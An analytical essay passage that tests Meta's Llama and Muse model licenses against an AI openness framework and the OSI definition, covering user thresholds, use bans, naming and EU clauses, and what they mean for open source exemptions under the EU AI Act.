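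This argument defends partial releases well, but it defends the badge less well. Forum members who argue about missing training code don't need a badge to know what a release lacks, while a buyer who has never heard of the three classes may read "Open Model" as full approval. Haddad's definitions add to the problem because they would let a producer call a release with no training code an "open source AI model", which the OSI's checklist would not allow.

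A single threshold hides differences between the systems on each side of it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call a division into open and closed a gross oversimplification, and show how much the result depends on the feature chosen. Almost half the text generators in their survey look open if open weights are enough, but only a handful do if the test is openness about instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. They also argue that a single criterion gives company lobbyists a single target. According to Tarkowski and Keller, the OSI's answer is that a binary standard makes clear which systems comply. That clarity helps a company's lawyers, who have to decide whether the company may use a model and cannot do much with a score of 0.6. The OSI is still discussing its definition, however, and its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reports on the first of a series of meetings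 about the definition's future.

White and colleagues combine a threshold with grades, which answers much of this objection, but only for models that pass. BLOOM, which has extensive documentation and one license that restricts harmful uses, gets the same result as a model whose producer published only the weights and banned commercial use. Users can see the difference in the tool's list of components, but only if they check more than whether a model has the badge.

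## Testing Meta's Llama licenses against the framework

White and colleagues mention Llama only briefly. The only Llama license they name is Llama 2's, which they list among several that are not open source, citing a 2023 post by the OSI. Their objections to limits on output and to licenses that some users must negotiate also fit Llama 2, though they do not name Meta there. They do not apply their seven steps to a Llama release, so the result has to be worked out from Meta's license texts.

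### The clauses from Llama 2 to Llama 4

| Clause | Versions | Part of the Open Source Definition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Point 5 (persons or groups) |
| Acceptable use policy | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Point 6 (fields of endeavor) |
| No using output to improve other language models | Llama 2 and 3 | Point 6 |
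| Models trained on output must have names that start with "Llama" | Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | None clearly |
| No rights in multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 | Point 5 |

The 700 million threshold has not changed since 2023. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a company has no rights if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. It must ask Meta for a license, which Meta may grant "in its sole discretion". The count includes users of products that don't involve AI. Meta counts users only once per version, so a company that later passes the threshold keeps its rights to that version but may have none to the next. Very few companies are that large, but point 5 has no exception for small groups.

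The license also requires users to follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Much of what the policy bans is already illegal, such as fraud and human trafficking, but it also bans lawful work, including military uses, the nuclear industry and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. For example, Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says an electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, although it could use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid. Researchers and government agencies whose plans fall under a ban can write to Meta, which decides case by case, whereas an open source license would not require anyone to ask permission.

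Meta has relaxed its rules on output. The Llama 2 license (Meta, 2023) barred people from using the model or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives, and Meta kept the ban for Llama 3. The ban fails point 6 because it closes off one field of endeavor, building rival language models. Meta's FAQ now describes the old ban as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise", which is broader than the license text. A developer who used Llama 3's output to train an image classifier would have broken the rule as the FAQ describes it, but apparently not as the license states it.

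Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* removes the ban and lets developers train other models on the output, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". The same rule appears in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). It applies even when the new model contains no part of Llama, for example when a developer trains a separate model on a synthetic dataset generated with Llama. The rule doesn't exclude any person or purpose, so it is hard to place under point 5 or 6. Still, it requires much more than the copyright notice in the MIT license, because a company has to begin its product's name with another company's brand.

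Meta added the EU exclusion to its use policy with Llama 3.2. The policy grants no rights in Meta's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. This clearly fails point 5. People in the EU may still use a finished product that contains the model, and a company based elsewhere may sell such a product in the EU and have its European staff work on it. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* therefore overstates the clause when it says that Meta excludes "any persons in the European Union" from using the model. That description is more accurate for European developers who want Llama 4, because both released models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal.

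### What Meta released and withheld

The European Open Source AI Index (OSAI), which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld introduced, records what is publicly available for Llama 4. Its entry, *Llama 4*, was last updated in September 2025. The following assessment is based on that entry and the license text.

| Component | Llama 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Released under the Llama license | Fails license check |
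| Architecture and inference code | Released under the Llama license | Fails license check |
| Model card | Released, apparently under the same license | Probably fails license check |
| Technical report or research paper | None found | Missing |
| Data card | None found | Missing |
| Training code | None found | Missing |
| Training data | Described in general terms | Missing |

Llama 4 does not qualify for any class because its weights fail the license check. Every earlier version back to Llama 2 fails for the same reason, since all their licenses include the threshold and the use policy. Llama would also not meet Haddad's own definition of an open source AI model, which requires licenses without restriction, although he does not apply the definition to Llama in his post.

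If Meta had released the same Llama 4 files under Apache 2.0, the checker would still have to decide whether the model card could also serve as the technical report and the data card, since White and colleagues allow producers to combine documents. If it could, Llama 4 might reach Class III, but it could not reach Class II without the training code.

Meta describes its training data as a mix of publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* credits Meta for disclosing how it acquires data, and also mentions web crawling. But an auditor couldn't tell from these categories whether a particular website was in the training data. For the fine-tuning data, the index found only an assurance of high quality.

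### The OSI's campaign and Meta's defense

When Llama 2 came out, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* reported that the OSI had asked Meta to correct its "misstatement". The OSI based its case on the threshold and the use policy, and argued that some banned fields, such as work with controlled substances, might be highly beneficial to society. It added that even a duty to obey the law can cause trouble where laws conflict or are unjust. But it welcomed the release and did not question Meta's wish to limit competitive use.

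The later post is much angrier. In it the Open Source Initiative (OSI) accuses Meta of open washing and urges readers to press Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, to change the license. This campaign to make one company stop using a word is the OSI's, not Haddad's or White and colleagues'. White and colleagues cite the OSI's first post several times, on false labelling as well as restrictive licenses, but make no demands of Meta.

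Meta defends the term by pointing to what developers can do with the models. At the launch of Llama 2, Zuckerberg said that open source drives innovation because it lets more developers build with new technology. Fortune (2023) reported his statement along with the license's 700 million-user threshold. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that developers need to fine-tune models on their own data, keep that data private and avoid being locked in to one supplier.

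Llama does offer much of this. The license is free of charge and lets people change the model, pass it on, and own their changes. Meta also says it cannot see what people type into a model they run themselves, so a law firm could use Llama on its own computers without sending clients' files to anyone. The threshold will never matter for most companies. These are good reasons to want downloadable weights, but they don't justify the name "open source", because "open-weight" describes the same benefits without implying that everyone may use the model for any purpose.

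Meta is more careful in its legal texts than in its publicity. The Llama 4 license refers to "Meta's proprietary Llama 4". Meta does not answer yes to the FAQ question of whether Llama models are open source. It says they come under "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse. Preventing misuse could justify many of the bans in the use policy, but it does not explain the 700-million-user threshold, since a company that large is no more likely than a small one to use the model for fraud. The threshold is more likely meant to keep the largest competitors from using Meta's work for free.

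When the OSI released its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, Meta rejected it. A spokesperson told The Verge that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that earlier definitions do not cover the complexity of modern models. Meta has a point about missing components, since people still disagree over whether a model needs open training data, but this doesn't justify the license's terms. The threshold and the use policy fail the older definition for software, which applies because the Llama license covers code as well as weights. The OSI made the same point in its second post without mentioning the new definition.

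The Linux Foundation became involved in this dispute in 2025 through a Meta-sponsored study, which led critics to accuse Meta of open washing, ITPro reported. Their suspicion is understandable, because a company that calls restricted models open source gains when it pays for a study in which a respected foundation praises open source AI. Readers may assume that the praise covers Llama. Sponsorship alone doesn't prove that the findings were wrong or that the foundation endorsed Meta's use of the term "open source". But it does put the foundation in an awkward position, since its own staff had helped write a framework under which Llama gets no class. The foundation could have avoided most of the problem by stating in the study which models pass that framework's license check. None of this is evidence of Haddad's view of the study or of Meta.

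### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta began 2026 by moving away from open releases, making its first Muse model, Muse Spark, proprietary. However, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised the family would include "new open source models". Two releases with downloadable weights followed, under very different terms.

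The smaller one, Muse Glimmer, came out in August with 30 billion parameters. *Optime 30B*, by the Hugging Face user arpecious, reproduces Meta's model card, which gives the license as Apache 2.0. On that license, Muse Glimmer's weights pass the framework's check, and its class would depend on which other components Meta published. It is the clearest sign that Meta can release a model without a user threshold or a use policy in the license. Around the same time, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Fortune (2026) described the essay as a commitment to open source and reported that Meta also planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model.

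Meta did so on 15 October, but under a new Muse Model License rather than Apache 2.0. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the license as having "limited commercial terms". Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) explains that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months. Developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software without a fee. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the license bans military and critical infrastructure uses.

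This threshold is far lower than Llama's, but it applies to only one line of business. It would restrict a medium-sized cloud company that Llama's threshold would not, while a social network with a billion users could apparently put the model in its own app. The revenue limit and the bans still fail points 5 and 6, so Muse Spark Open doesn't qualify for any class either.

The label has improved, however. Meta calls Muse Spark Open an "open-weight" model throughout the announcement and does not call it open source. For this model at least, that label is accurate and is what the OSI had been asking for. The word "Open" in the product's name is more doubtful, since White and colleagues reserve it for components without restrictions on use, but readers can learn what kind of release it is from the first sentence of the announcement.

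### Why the label has legal weight in the EU

In the EU, whether a model is open source or only open-weight can determine which documents its provider must produce. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers are exempt from these requirements if they release the model under a free and open source license and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Providers from outside the EU that meet these conditions also do not have to appoint a representative there.

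Even with the exemption, open source providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk lose the exemption whatever their license, and the Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A separate exemption covers finished AI systems released under open source licenses, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions, or have to meet its transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

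Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025 on which licenses qualify, limits triggered by the number of users count against a license, as do bans on commercial use and requirements to obtain a separate commercial license for certain uses. Llama's 700 million threshold matches the user limit almost exactly, and the separate agreement for companies that host Muse Spark Open resembles the commercial license requirement. Neither model should therefore qualify, whatever Meta calls it, while Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 license would meet this part of the test.

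The Commission is more lenient than the OSI about safety restrictions. In limited circumstances, it accepts proportionate license restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A producer with a carefully drafted ban on dangerous uses might qualify for the exemption and still get no class under White and colleagues' framework. The Commission might therefore give some weight to BigScience's reasons for restricting BLOOM.

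A regulator cannot use a model's class alone to decide whether its provider must hand over the documentation. A Class I model might pose a systemic risk and have to meet every obligation. Another model might miss Class III only because its producer published no evaluation results, yet qualify for the exemption, because the Act does not make publishing them a condition. The framework's license check is more useful here than its classes. Like the regulator's decision, its result for each component is a yes or no, and it would quickly flag a clause like Llama's threshold. A provider would still have to compare any restriction with the Commission's guidelines before relying on the exemption.
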